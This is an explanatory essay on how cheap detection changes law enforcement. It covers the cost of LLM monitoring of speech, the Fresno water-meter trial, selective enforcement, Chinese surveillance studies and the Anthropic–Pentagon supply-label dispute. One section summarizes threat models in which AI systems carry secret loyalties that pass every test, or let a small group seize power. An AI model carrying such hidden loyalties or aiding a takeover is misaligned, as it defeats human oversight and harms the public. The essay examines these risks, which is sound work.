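Suppose an officer needs an hour to stop a jaywalker, write up the offense and collect the fine, and that hour costs the city $40. If the city thinks penalizing a jaywalker is worth $1, it ignores jaywalking. If a camera and software can handle the case for $0.40, the city gains 60 cents each time and has a reason to pursue every case. The table applies the same test to four rules, with invented values.

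| Violation | Value of pursuing it (v) | Enforced at $40 a case? | At $4? | At $0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light | $60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding slightly | $15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jaywalking | $1 | No | No | Yes |
| Putting the trash out too early | $0.50 | No | No | Yes |

The city goes from enforcing one rule to four, though the law has not changed. If the city keeps the fines, v rises by the amount it expects to collect, and it may enforce a rule for the money even if nobody cares about the rule.

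Penalties also become harsher in practice. Suppose someone breaks a minor rule twice a week and the fine is $20. If the police catch one violation in 500, that person pays about $4 a year. If cameras catch half and the person's habits stay the same, they pay $1,040. To keep the yearly total at about $4, legislators would have to cut the fine to 8 cents.

### Perfect detection in Fresno

Fresno, California, tested something close to this. Since the mid-1990s it had limited outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week, and it relied on five part-time inspectors to catch offenders. By 2013 every single-family home had a smart meter that reported its water use every fifteen minutes. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023), 68 percent of households broke the watering rule at least once in the summer of 2016, and the city punished only 0.4 percent of violations.

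In the summer of 2018, the researchers and the city randomly assigned about 89,000 households to automated enforcement or to enforcement by inspectors. Meters record how much water a household uses but not what it is used for, so the software counted any use above a set hourly amount at a prohibited time as lawn watering. The city notified households by letter and added fines to their water bills, without publicly identifying anyone. Automation raised the share of households fined from 0.1 to 14.3 percent, and violations fell by 17 percent.

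This detection effect is clear but modest for a system that caught every violation above its threshold. The first violation brought only a warning, and the trial lasted three months, so some people may not have bothered to reprogram their sprinklers. The researchers expect a permanent program to have a larger effect. Households facing half or a quarter of the normal fine broke the rule as often as those facing the full fine, which fits the Říčany finding that the size of a fine matters little.

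The meters made detection almost free, but calls disputing or complaining about enforcement rose by 1,102 percent, and in August the city stopped issuing penalties for 12 days to work through the backlog. It later suspended fines, weakened the watering rules and adopted new ones that in effect outlawed automated enforcement. An enforcer's c therefore includes political backlash, which rises with the number of people it catches.

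### The price of reading what people say

Cameras and meters detect physical acts, but rules about what people say, such as bans on insulting officials or organizing a protest, used to be harder to enforce because a person had to listen. Language models can now do much of that listening.

Companies charge for these models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A person speaks very roughly 12,000 words a day, or 16,000 tokens. Adding 3,000 words of messages brings the total to about 20,000 tokens. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) gives the price of its Muse Ember model, released in November, as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Reading one person's day therefore costs

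20,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.002

or 73 cents a year. If the model also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each person, the cost would rise by an eighth.

Speech has to be transcribed first, which costs more than reading the text. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, announced in December 2026, transcribes audio for $0.10 an hour. Saying 12,000 words takes about 80 minutes, so transcribing them costs about $0.13.

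| Cost per year | Reading 20,000 tokens a day | Transcribing 80 minutes of speech a day |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $0.73 | $49 |
| A city of ten million | $7.3 million | $490 million |
| A billion people | $730 million | $49 billion |

These are list prices, and an authority that ran its own models might pay less. To record speech, it would also need microphones near everyone, which is a much bigger obstacle than the price. Reading only messages, which are already text, would cost about $150 million a year for a billion people, if the authority could get access to them.

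Video costs more to monitor than text. If a model examines one frame from a camera every ten seconds and each frame counts as 250 tokens, one camera costs about $79 a year, more than a hundred times as much as reading everything a person says and writes. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at more than 600 million. Monitoring them all this way would cost about $47 billion a year. Specialized software that only matches faces or number plates should be much cheaper, but it can't follow a conversation.

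A cheap model will misjudge some of what it reads, so an authority might send doubtful cases to a better one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Meta's stronger model, Muse Wonder, costs about 50 times as much per task as Muse Ember. If Ember referred one person in a hundred to Wonder, the bill would rise by only half.

AI prices are also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $730 million needed to read a billion people's words would fall to $56 million in a year. The decline slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold after two years. At the slower rate, the cost after a year would be $155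 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. Benchmarks are only a rough guide to the cost of real work, and the trend may not last, but reading messages already costs too little to restrain a government that has access to them.

### What stays expensive

Once detection is nearly free, most of c comes from the steps after detection. Someone has to hear appeals, collect fines from people who don't want to pay, and correct mistakes. An arrest takes officers, a cell and usually a court, no matter how the police found the suspect.

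Cheap detection therefore helps least with serious crimes, because punishing them takes labor. If an arrest and prosecution cost $5,000, saving $40 on detection hardly matters, although identifying a suspect who would otherwise have escaped might matter. The saving matters most for minor rules whose penalties a computer can impose, such as a fine deducted from an account or a refused train ticket.

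Once a city has a screen for publicly exposing offenders, adding another face costs it almost nothing, and the audience does the punishing. The city might choose public exposure for that reason alone, even if a private fine would deter people just as well.

### Errors multiply with the number of checks

Suppose a system checks a million people, 500 of whom have broken a rule. It detects 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will then flag

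500 × 0.95 = 475 violators

999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent people

About two-thirds of the people the system flags have done nothing wrong, even though it is right about 99.9 percent of innocent people. This happens because innocent people far outnumber violators. If 200,000 of the million people had broken the rule, the same system would make 190,000 correct flags and 800 wrong ones, so almost every flag would be right. The share of flags that are wrong therefore depends on how common the violation is, as well as on the system's accuracy.

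Some systems make far fewer mistakes than this. At the false alert rate that police reported in Croydon, a million checks would produce about two wrong flags. But matching a face to a photograph is a narrower task than judging whether a message breaks a rule. People joke, quote others and exaggerate, and a model reading one message may fail to distinguish these.

If a model read a billion people's words every day and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, it would produce a million false accusations a day. Having a person review each one for five minutes, at $20 an hour, would cost $1.7 million a day, nearly as much as the $2 million spent on reading. An authority can avoid this expense by acting on the flags without checking them. The people wrongly flagged then suffer the consequences of the errors, while the enforcer's c stays low.

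Mistakes in the rules themselves are worse, because software applies them to everyone. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes how programmers, mostly by accident, put incorrect rules into systems that decided who received public benefits. The systems cut people's benefits without explanation and often kept no record that would show why. *The Automated State* (2024) cites two other failures: Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and the Dutch child benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in January 2021.

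A city can undo most of the harm from a mistaken private fine by canceling it and refunding the money, but a mistaken public accusation also changes what other people believe. If 10,000 people see the accusation and a tenth of them see the correction, the other 9,000 may still believe it. Some who see the correction may remain suspicious, and copies can circulate after the police delete the original. The correction in Dong Mingzhu's case spread widely because she was famous.

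The order of the stages therefore matters more when a penalty is public. A private system can issue a fine and let people appeal before they pay, but an appeal after a public display comes too late to prevent the harm. Checking before display would remove most errors, but it would require the labor that automation was supposed to save.

### Should every violation be punished?

*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes the "Watcher", a machine that immediately and unerringly reports who committed virtually every crime. Legal scholars disagree about whether a society should want such a machine. In *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, Mulligan (2008) asked when the law should use technology like this and when it should limit it. At the time, the record industry was already using automated web crawlers to look for illegal copies of songs.

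One argument for full enforcement is that it treats people alike. Officers who can stop only a few offenders may choose them by neighborhood, race or mood, whereas a meter applies the same threshold to every house. Penalties can also be milder when nearly everyone gets caught; in Fresno, quarter-size fines worked as well as full ones. The case for full enforcement is stronger for serious crimes. A Stanford CIS (2010) article, otherwise sympathetic to critics of perfect enforcement, asks whether we would really decline to eliminate murder if we could.

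Automated enforcement does not guarantee milder penalties. A city can switch on its cameras in a day, but legislators must decide separately to reduce each fine, and an authority that keeps the fines has a reason not to ask them to. New York's $50 camera fine shows that legislators can set lower fines when they write a new law for cameras, but most laws predate the cameras. Milder penalties may not make enforcement acceptable either. In Fresno, households facing lower fines complained as often as those facing higher fines, so the amount probably wasn't what bothered them.

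The other side holds that imperfect enforcement is useful. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue for deliberately preserving some inefficiency. They say that people judge circumstances better than machines do, and that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming officers would be lenient. For example, an officer who stops a man for speeding while his wife is in labor beside him may escort them to the hospital, whereas a camera would send him a ticket.

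Imperfect enforcement also gives people room to break a bad law, and so to change it. The Stanford article cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's concern that civil disobedience is impossible when technology prevents the act itself, so Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus. Schneier on Security similarly predicts that AI surveillance will have "profound chilling effects" on democracy and social progress. For example, every US state once banned gay sex. If the police had been able to punish every couple, gay people would have found it much harder to meet, organize and persuade others that the laws were wrong.

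Michael Rich, a law professor at Elon University, thinks whether technology should make a crime impossible to commit depends on the type of offense. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* explains that he accepts such prevention for strict-liability offenses, which don't depend on what the person intended and usually include speeding. By this reasoning, a device that limits a car's speed is acceptable. For most other crimes, he thinks such prevention threatens people's freedom of thought, including the freedom to think about committing a crime and decide not to. His argument does not directly apply to street screens, because a pedestrian can still choose to cross. It applies better to software that reads private messages and acts before anyone has done anything.

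Defenders of full enforcement can reasonably reply that inefficient enforcement is a poor way to show mercy, because it spares the drunk driver along with the frightened husband, and anyone the police happen to like. Designers can instead build leniency into the system, as New York did by ignoring the first ten miles per hour over the limit and Fresno did by starting with a warning. These allowances are the same for everyone, although designers can't foresee every good excuse.

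Full enforcement may also get rid of bad laws faster. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. A rule that the police apply to one person in 250 annoys few voters, but when Fresno's meters applied the watering rule to everyone, the city weakened it.

Grant's argument works if the people who get punished can change the law. Even in Fresno, wealthy households complained more than others, so the pressure was uneven. In Iran, where women could not vote out the headscarf rule, they relied on the police being able to seize only a limited number of cars. Inefficient enforcement is most valuable where people have no other protection against a bad law, and governments in those places have the least reason to preserve it.

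### Choosing whom to punish

Under full enforcement, at least nobody chooses whom to punish. In practice, when detection is cheap but penalties are expensive to impose, an authority will record far more violations than it can punish. Whoever controls enforcement then has to decide which of them to act on, which is called selective enforcement.

When systems monitor many rules, almost everyone ends up with a record. Suppose there are 20 minor rules and a person has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given month. The chance of breaking none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, over a month and about 1 in 200,000 over a year. In Fresno, two-thirds of households broke the same rule in one summer.

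Suppose punishing a journalist is worth $1,000 to an official, whichever rule the journalist broke. Under the old system, officers might have had to follow the journalist for three weeks to catch a violation, which would take 120 hours of work and cost $4,800. The official would probably have given up. With records already on file, the official can search the journalist's name and find a violation for a few cents. The case now passes the test v > c, because c is only a few cents and v includes the value to the official of hurting this particular person.

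Each of these penalties can look lawful. Suppose a city has records of 200,000 violators but only enough staff to penalize 500 of them, and 400 of the violators are critics of the mayor. The city penalizes all 400 critics and 100 other people. A critic who appeals will lose if the only question is whether the violation happened, because it did. To show the abuse, the critic would have to show that the city punished every critic but only about one in 2,000 of the others. That requires the records of the people the city let off, which the city holds.

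Better accuracy doesn't help here, and neither do some privacy protections. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) discusses searches that reveal a person to the police only when that person has very probably committed the offense. It argues that these searches protect innocent people but still endanger society because they detect crime too well. If nearly everyone has broken some rule, the searches reveal nearly everyone to the police.

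Public exposure makes selective enforcement more powerful. A screen showing the journalist crossing on red is truthful, but viewers cannot tell that the city left out thousands of other people who did the same. Public exposure also costs less than a prosecution and does not require persuading a judge.

A city could remove the choice by drawing the 500 cases at random, if someone outside the city government could check the draw. But random selection would not prevent threats. A journalist who learns that the record exists may drop a story to keep the record from coming out. The city would then never have to use the record, and the threat would not appear in its enforcement figures.

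## Does cheap enforcement concentrate power?

An official who can search everyone's records needs hardly any help to threaten a journalist. Ruling a whole country takes far more help, and some of the people who provide it can say no. Power becomes more concentrated when a few people gain control over many and fewer others can refuse, block or remove them. The argument that AI will concentrate it has five steps:

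1. Ruling many people has required the cooperation of many enforcers, such as police officers, soldiers, clerks and informers.
2. Enforcers can refuse, and the risk that they will has limited what rulers do.
3. AI can do much of the enforcers' work.
4. A few people control the AI.
5. So a few people can rule with less consent from everyone else.

There is little doubt that rulers have historically needed enforcers. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers to watch 16 million people. At today's prices, a language model could read that many people's messages for less than $3 million a year. The other steps in the argument are more open to dispute.

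### When enforcers refuse

In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, claimed victory in an election that his opponents said he had rigged. His defense minister and a senior general mutinied, and crowds surrounded their camp to protect them. The troops Marcos sent would not attack the crowds, and he fled the country within days.

A refusal can also fail to prevent violence. When the Chinese leadership ordered the army into Beijing in 1989, the commander of one army group refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, and other units carried out the killing.

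In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) collected data on all known major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They argue that nonviolent campaigns are better than armed ones at neutralizing a ruler's security forces and winning over his supporters. Their 2011 book of the same name reports that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as armed ones. According to Levine's notes on the book, security forces defected in 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns. Large and diverse movements are more likely to include people with personal ties to the police or army, and soldiers will hesitate to shoot at a crowd that may include their relatives.

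These figures don't prove that defections bring rulers down, because soldiers may desert a ruler partly because he is already losing. Security forces also obey terrible orders, as Iran's did in January 2026. The possibility of refusal is therefore an unreliable limit on rulers, though the Philippine case is hard to explain without it.

Machines would weaken that limit. Suppose a police force has 10,000 officers and is ordered to clear the streets every night, which takes 4,000 of them. The order fails if more than 60 percent refuse.

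| Share of the work done by machines | Officers needed | Refusals needed to stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | More than 60% |
| 50% | 2,000 | More than 80% |
| 75% | 1,000 | More than 90% |
| 95% | 200 | More than 98% |

The ruler can also choose the most loyal 200 and pay each of them twenty times as much for the same money.

### Coups and slow drift

Two works from 2025 describe different ways of losing this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought, describes three ways advanced AI could let someone seize power without the cooperation this has always required. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every test and act on those loyalties after an army has adopted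 them. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons far better than anyone who might stop them.

Automated enforcement mostly contributes to the first of these dangers. A camera network that identifies protesters, or software that freezes their bank accounts, will work the same way no matter who gives the instructions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone planning it. States serve people's interests partly because states depend on people, according to the paper. Governments need workers to pay taxes, as well as soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. Even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces. If AI does this work, governments have less reason to care what people want, even if elections continue.

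Each decision to replace people with machines can look sensible on its own. A police department buys software because it costs less than patrols, and an army automates because a rival army has. Officials who insist on keeping people in these jobs fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. The comparison supports their claim that a state's dependence on its citizens matters, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, shows that the outcome isn't inevitable.

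Others might catch the plotters of a coup, but gradual disempowerment may have no plotters to catch. A successful coup leaves a few people in charge, while gradual disempowerment could leave even the nominal rulers without much control, because they rely on AI systems to tell them what is happening and what to do about it. The conclusion that "a few people can rule" therefore fits the coup better. But a gradual loss of human enforcers would also make a later coup easier, since the plotters would have fewer people to persuade.

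Both accounts depend on AI improving much further. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Existing software can read messages and match faces, but it cannot physically detain a protester. The evidence on political control so far concerns this more limited automation.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

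Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government purchases, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies.

Police in China bought more of the software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an area usually centered on a city, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both, so the researchers used the weather to rule this out. When people are protesting elsewhere in the country, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city also protest, but it gives the police no other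 obvious reason to buy software. Purchases rose by more, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, after unrest that the weather helped to explain.

Weather that favors protest raised unrest less where police had bought more of the technology. A one-standard-deviation shift towards such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where police had an average amount, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by agencies outside public security, such as schools and hospitals. This last result counts against the idea that places keen on new technology simply have calmer politics.

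This is the best available evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government keep control. However, police chose where to buy the technology, so its distribution was not random, and the result was only marginally significant in two of the four versions of the analysis. The study counts local incidents, including threats to boycott, rather than attempts to overthrow the government. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

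Their staffing results are directly relevant to whether AI can do enforcers' work. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs instead of patrols. The software was replacing some patrol officers while creating work for people who interpret its output.

The purchases also improved the technology. Companies that won a public security contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, many of them commercial. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police purchases prompted by protests in one Chinese city can thus make better tools available to governments elsewhere.

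### Arresting organizers instead of buying support

Better information may also change how a government treats everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators struggle to identify their most determined opponents because frightened people hide their views. Dictators therefore spend on broad benefits such as welfare to keep moderate critics from joining the determined ones. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

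Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 people capable of organizing a revolt. Giving everyone $50 a year to keep them content costs $50 million. If the police detained 1,000 people at random, they would have about a one in ten chance of catching even one organizer. Suppose instead that software reads everyone's messages and flags 1,000 suspects, including 90 of the organizers. Reading the messages costs about $150,000 a year, and detaining all the suspects at $20,000 each brings the total to a little over $20 million. The ruler spends almost $30 million less than by paying everyone and removes 90 percent of the organizers, along with 910 other people.

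Xu looked for this pattern in China's Golden Shield Project, which gave local police population databases, identity checks at stations and hotels, and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, ahead of 280 others. Using data on roughly 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007, Xu compared how spending changed in those with and without the completed system.

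Spending on public security rose by an additional 11.6 percent in the counties that had finished early. A second method, which accounts for the effect of earlier spending on later spending, gave an estimate of 3.6 percent. Xu treats these as upper and lower bounds. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the same counties.

For the project's second phase, Xu studied 660 counties and districts that piloted networks of street cameras in three waves. Pilot areas recorded about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other areas. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled.

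The first comparison is weaker. Xu identified the early prefectures from awards that the security ministry gave for finishing the project well. Places that won these awards may also have put more effort into policing in other ways, and the data cover only two years after completion. The camera result draws on several waves of pilot areas and twelve years of data, and prisoner numbers in the last wave had followed almost the same path as elsewhere before the cameras arrived. The result could still overstate the effect if the cameras, or the attention they attracted, made arrests more likely to be recorded.

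Xu later studied how surveillance affects people who are not arrested, using an experiment, a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. According to the abstract of his talk (Rutgers, 2022), both digital surveillance and human informers discouraged political participation. He expects digital surveillance to meet less resistance because people find it less intrusive.

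The effect on ordinary obedience may not last. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more carefully, partly because they watch themselves and each other. The effect weakens as people get used to surveillance and revise their estimates of the risk, as drivers did after the publicized crackdown on drunk driving. This would matter little to a ruler who mainly wants to find organizers, because people are easier to watch when they have stopped thinking about the cameras.

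### Why the failure of shaming is little comfort

Governments may be able to use street screens and similar technology to control people, even though there is little good evidence that the screens make people obey. Keeping a crossing orderly requires changing the behavior of thousands of pedestrians. A ruler who wants to prevent a revolt does not have to reform anyone, and may only need to stop a few people from organizing.

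The economist Timur Kuran's 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe explains why. He argued that people who hate a government often pretend to support it, and that each of them will protest openly only once enough others do. In a group of ten, the first person might protest alone, the second if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on. The first person's protest brings out the second, they bring out the third, and soon all ten are protesting. If the police arrest the first person beforehand, nobody protests, although the other nine dislike the government as much as ever.

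That explains how targeted arrests could work without persuading anybody. Xu cites research on Guatemala with a similar finding. Police could destroy opposition groups if they had enough information to attack them while they were still organizing in secret, but repressing open protests provoked more dissent.

The weaknesses of public shaming don't matter much for this purpose. An arrest works without an audience that recognizes the offender and disapproves, and it doesn't become less effective when the police arrest others too. Targeted arrests also affect few families, and most citizens may never hear of them, so they are less likely to cause a backlash like the one over Fresno's water meters.

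Even errors are less of an obstacle for a ruler who doesn't face courts or voters. In the example above, 910 of the 1,000 people detained had done nothing. That error rate would ruin a system of traffic fines, but such a ruler may accept it, and the arrests of innocent people may frighten others into silence.

Publicity could harm such a ruler. A screen full of violators shows how many people reject the rule, which, in Kuran's terms, may persuade a second and third person to defy it openly. Every woman in Iran who went out without a headscarf sent the same signal, which may be one reason to text warnings instead of displaying faces. A government trying to suppress an unpopular cause would have good reason to detect people and punish them quietly. The weak evidence for a publicity effect therefore offers little reassurance, because the evidence for detection is stronger, and that is a reason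 for concern.

### What rulers still can't do alone

Automated enforcement still needs people. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes China's system as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organizations. The Golden Shield could flag a petitioner's ticket, but officers still had to go to the station. In Xu's data, early adopters spent more on security, perhaps because better information gave police more people to pursue. The later facial recognition study found less hiring, but not that police could do without officers.

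The technicians who run the machines can also refuse to work. Suppose machines do 95 percent of the work in the earlier example, and 50 engineers keep them running. The ruler then depends on 250 people instead of 4,000, so he can more easily watch them, reward them and replace any whose loyalty he doubts. But if the 50 engineers stop work together and nobody else can operate the system, he loses most of the police force at once. Whether automation strengthens the ruler therefore depends on how easily he can replace the engineers and how much of their work AI can take over.

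Many companies produce facial recognition in China. Beraja and colleagues counted 7,837, of which 1,095 had at least one public security contract. Having many suppliers may give a government more power, because no single company can stop it by refusing to sell. Control depends on who can give the system orders, and a single police ministry can buy from a thousand companies.

Fear of punishment can also leave a ruler knowing less about who is dangerous, because people who know that software reads their messages may praise the government in them. In Xu's data, the gap in political prisoners between areas with and without cameras had closed by 2017. He suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but his data cannot show which. Records of people's travel and meetings are harder to fake than opinions, but a careful organizer can avoid phone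 tracking by leaving the phone at home.

Obedience that rests on fear can collapse without much warning. The Stasi had files on millions of people and still did not foresee how quickly East Germany would fall. In Kuran's example, each of ten people will protest only once enough others do. If the second person needs two others to protest first, one person protests and nobody follows. If a small grievance makes the second person willing to join after just one, all ten come out. The two situations look almost the same beforehand, so a ruler may not be able to tell them apart.

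However, hidden discontent is less of a safeguard if machines enforce the ruler's orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not attack them. A sudden protest can topple a government if the people with guns hold back. If machines guarded the streets and obeyed only the ruler, he might use the same march to identify the protesters. Many people would still be willing to join a revolt, but their numbers would no longer be enough to make anyone stand aside. Today's governments can't yet count on such machines, so sudden collapse remains possible, but *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the danger that this may change.

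### A supplier refuses the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States shows that an AI company's refusal can limit a government, but that the limit may be weak. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on an AI news site, recounts the dispute using the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Defense Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept such a term, but it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude created a "significant supply chain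 risk". The Department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

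According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If every form of mass surveillance is illegal, a contract for lawful uses already excludes it, and Anthropic's clause forbidding it adds little. The clause matters if some forms are legal, or if the government later changes its view of the law. Nothing published about the case proves that officials had a surveillance program in mind.

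They also reasonably objected to letting a supplier decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that software will keep working during an operation. The Department cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding and denied having a remote "kill switch".

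On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude when it trains each new version, and the judges thought the Department could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version forever. They also rejected the claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety, finding that the government had acted because the company refused a contract term.

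That reasoning also applies to other companies. Any company that trains new versions of its models can change what they will do, and if it tells the government that it will not permit some uses, it has also stated its willingness to restrict the product. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the same designation. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions on its product.

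Thousands of soldiers can each refuse to shoot, and a ruler may not know in advance how many will. Anthropic's refusal, by contrast, came from the leaders of one company, who could have decided otherwise, and the company had already loosened some of its terms for national security customers. The government knew whom to press and could look for another supplier. A supplier's refusal would be a stronger check if several suppliers kept the same limits, or if the people who build the models backed those limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google, both competitors, did file a brief supporting Anthropic, though in a personal capacity.

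On August 27 a federal court in California set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that it gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now the September ruling stands, and any company negotiating limits on how the Department uses its AI can see what may happen if it refuses the Department's terms.

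## Which legal limits exist, and do they meet the risk?

A supplier that refuses a government's terms is a weak check on that government, so much depends on what the law forbids. The rules in the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and New York are easiest to compare by whether they limit how authorities identify people, the public exposure of those people, the spread of penalties from one area of life to another, and who controls the system.

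### Two bans in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and two of these bans, in force since February 2, 2025, are directly relevant to automated public sanctioning.

One limit concerns social scoring. Neither governments nor companies may use AI to rate people over time on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfair treatment, meaning treatment that is out of proportion to what the person did or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Making it harder for frequent jaywalkers to get a bank loan, as Wang Jun suggested might happen, would break this rule because jaywalking has nothing to do with lending. China's court blacklist is a harder case because a court lists a debtor for defying a particular judgment. The process may therefore involve no AI and no rating over time, even though the travel ban has little to do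 with most debts.

The other ban stops police from using live facial recognition, or similar biometric matching, in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

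Even then, the country must have passed a law permitting such use. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Jinan's jaywalking cameras would almost certainly be illegal under the Act because crossing on red is not on the list. The Act also counts short delays as "real time" so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

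The ban has large gaps. It doesn't cover number plates, so it would not apply to Bengaluru's billboard. Police can search stored footage under looser conditions. Most importantly, the Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and a government looking for the organizers of a revolt would probably call its search a national security matter.

The AI Act has no general rule against displaying offenders, but older data protection law partly restricts the practice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Latvian law that let anyone who asked find out a driver's penalty points. Latvia argued that this made roads safer, but the court held that Latvia had not shown that disclosure was necessary, and warned that it could stigmatize drivers. A city that wanted to display offenders on a street screen would face the same objection and have little evidence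 to answer it.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Each country sets its own limits on fining public bodies, so a police force might face no fine.

Hungary tested the AI Act's rules almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament outlawed events like Budapest's Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Hungarian police compare still images with a government database, so it is debatable whether this counts as the real-time identification that the Act restricts. Around 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalize them. The size of the crowd seems to have protected the marchers more than the Act did.

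### China limits companies more than police

China's Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology took effect on June 1, 2025. Organizations that use the technology must have a specific purpose and a real need for it. They may not make it the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, and they may not install it in places such as hotel rooms or toilets. Anyone storing facial data on 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

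Equipment in public places must be marked with signs and necessary for public security. Traffic police could easily describe a jaywalking camera that way. The police also helped write these limits, because the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the measures jointly with the internet regulator.

China has done more to limit exposure. A State Council plan of June 2025 sorts records of untrustworthy conduct by seriousness. Authorities should generally not publish minor records, while ordinary ones stay public for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. Together with the 2026 rules on restoring a person's standing, these limits reduce the danger that one mistake stays searchable for life. Since January 2026, police must also seal records of minor public-order offenses, which makes it harder for employers to see them, but traffic violations come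 under a different law.

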